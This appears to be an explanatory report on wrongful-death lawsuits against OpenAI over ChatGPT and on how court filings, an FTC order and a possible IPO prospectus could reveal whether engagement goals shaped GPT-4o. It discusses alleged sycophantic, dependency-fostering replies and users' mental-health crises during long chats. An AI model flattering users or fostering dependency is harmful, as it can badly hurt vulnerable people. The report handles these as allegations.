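By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. Adam Raine, a California teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for weeks before he died in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that OpenAI had deliberately given GPT-4o features that foster psychological dependency. In November, two legal groups filed seven more cases in California, four of them over deaths. The groups alleged that OpenAI had designed the model to increase engagement through features such as memory and sycophantic replies, and released it despite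 internal warnings.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Earlier, after his parents sued, it had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That admission concerns how well the safeguards worked, not why OpenAI built the model as it did. The complaint's claims about motive are allegations that the plaintiffs hope to prove, not findings.

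The Times separately found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. Because reporters looked for them, these cases can't show how common such crises are or whether ChatGPT caused them. But the article says that some people used ChatGPT for many hours every day during their crises. In a count of daily users, they would have been indistinguishable from satisfied customers.

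OpenAI's goal probably did not depend on people in this condition. The company estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on outside estimates of ChatGPT's audience, the 5% goal meant at least 12 million more daily users. Even if all 560,000 had become new daily users, they would have made up less than 5% of that increase. A growth goal gives a company little reason to seek out vulnerable people, but it could lead the company to change the default model to please everyone slightly more, and the same change could affect a small number of people very badly.

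The plaintiffs would therefore have a stronger case on motive if they could show that OpenAI knew about this danger and accepted it for the sake of user numbers. They would need internal documents to show this, such as the trial results for HH, the Slack messages about sycophancy or the October memo, though even those would not prove that the model caused a particular death.

### What documents could still show

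Other court cases suggest what such documents might look like. In a September 2026 brief, news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright quoted internal messages. Search Engine Journal's *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that there was "no good reason to click" on a source once the chatbot had answered. The publishers chose the quotation to support their case, and it concerns links to news sites, not goals for daily users. But it suggests that Turley thought ChatGPT kept people by answering their questions fully, which is closer to OpenAI's account of itself than to its critics' account.

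Regulators can also demand documents. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm. The order was part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

OpenAI may eventually disclose more in its stock-market prospectus. The company announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially to go public, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). According to Business Today, executives have signalled a flotation in early 2027. Altman said in September 2026 that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns.

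Under US rules, a company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. In guidance issued in 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission also asks companies that disclose measures such as daily users to define them, explain how they calculate them and describe how managers use them. If OpenAI includes daily users, it should have to say how it uses the figure, but it could do so in a sentence or two without revealing whether it considers return visits when choosing which model to release to the public.
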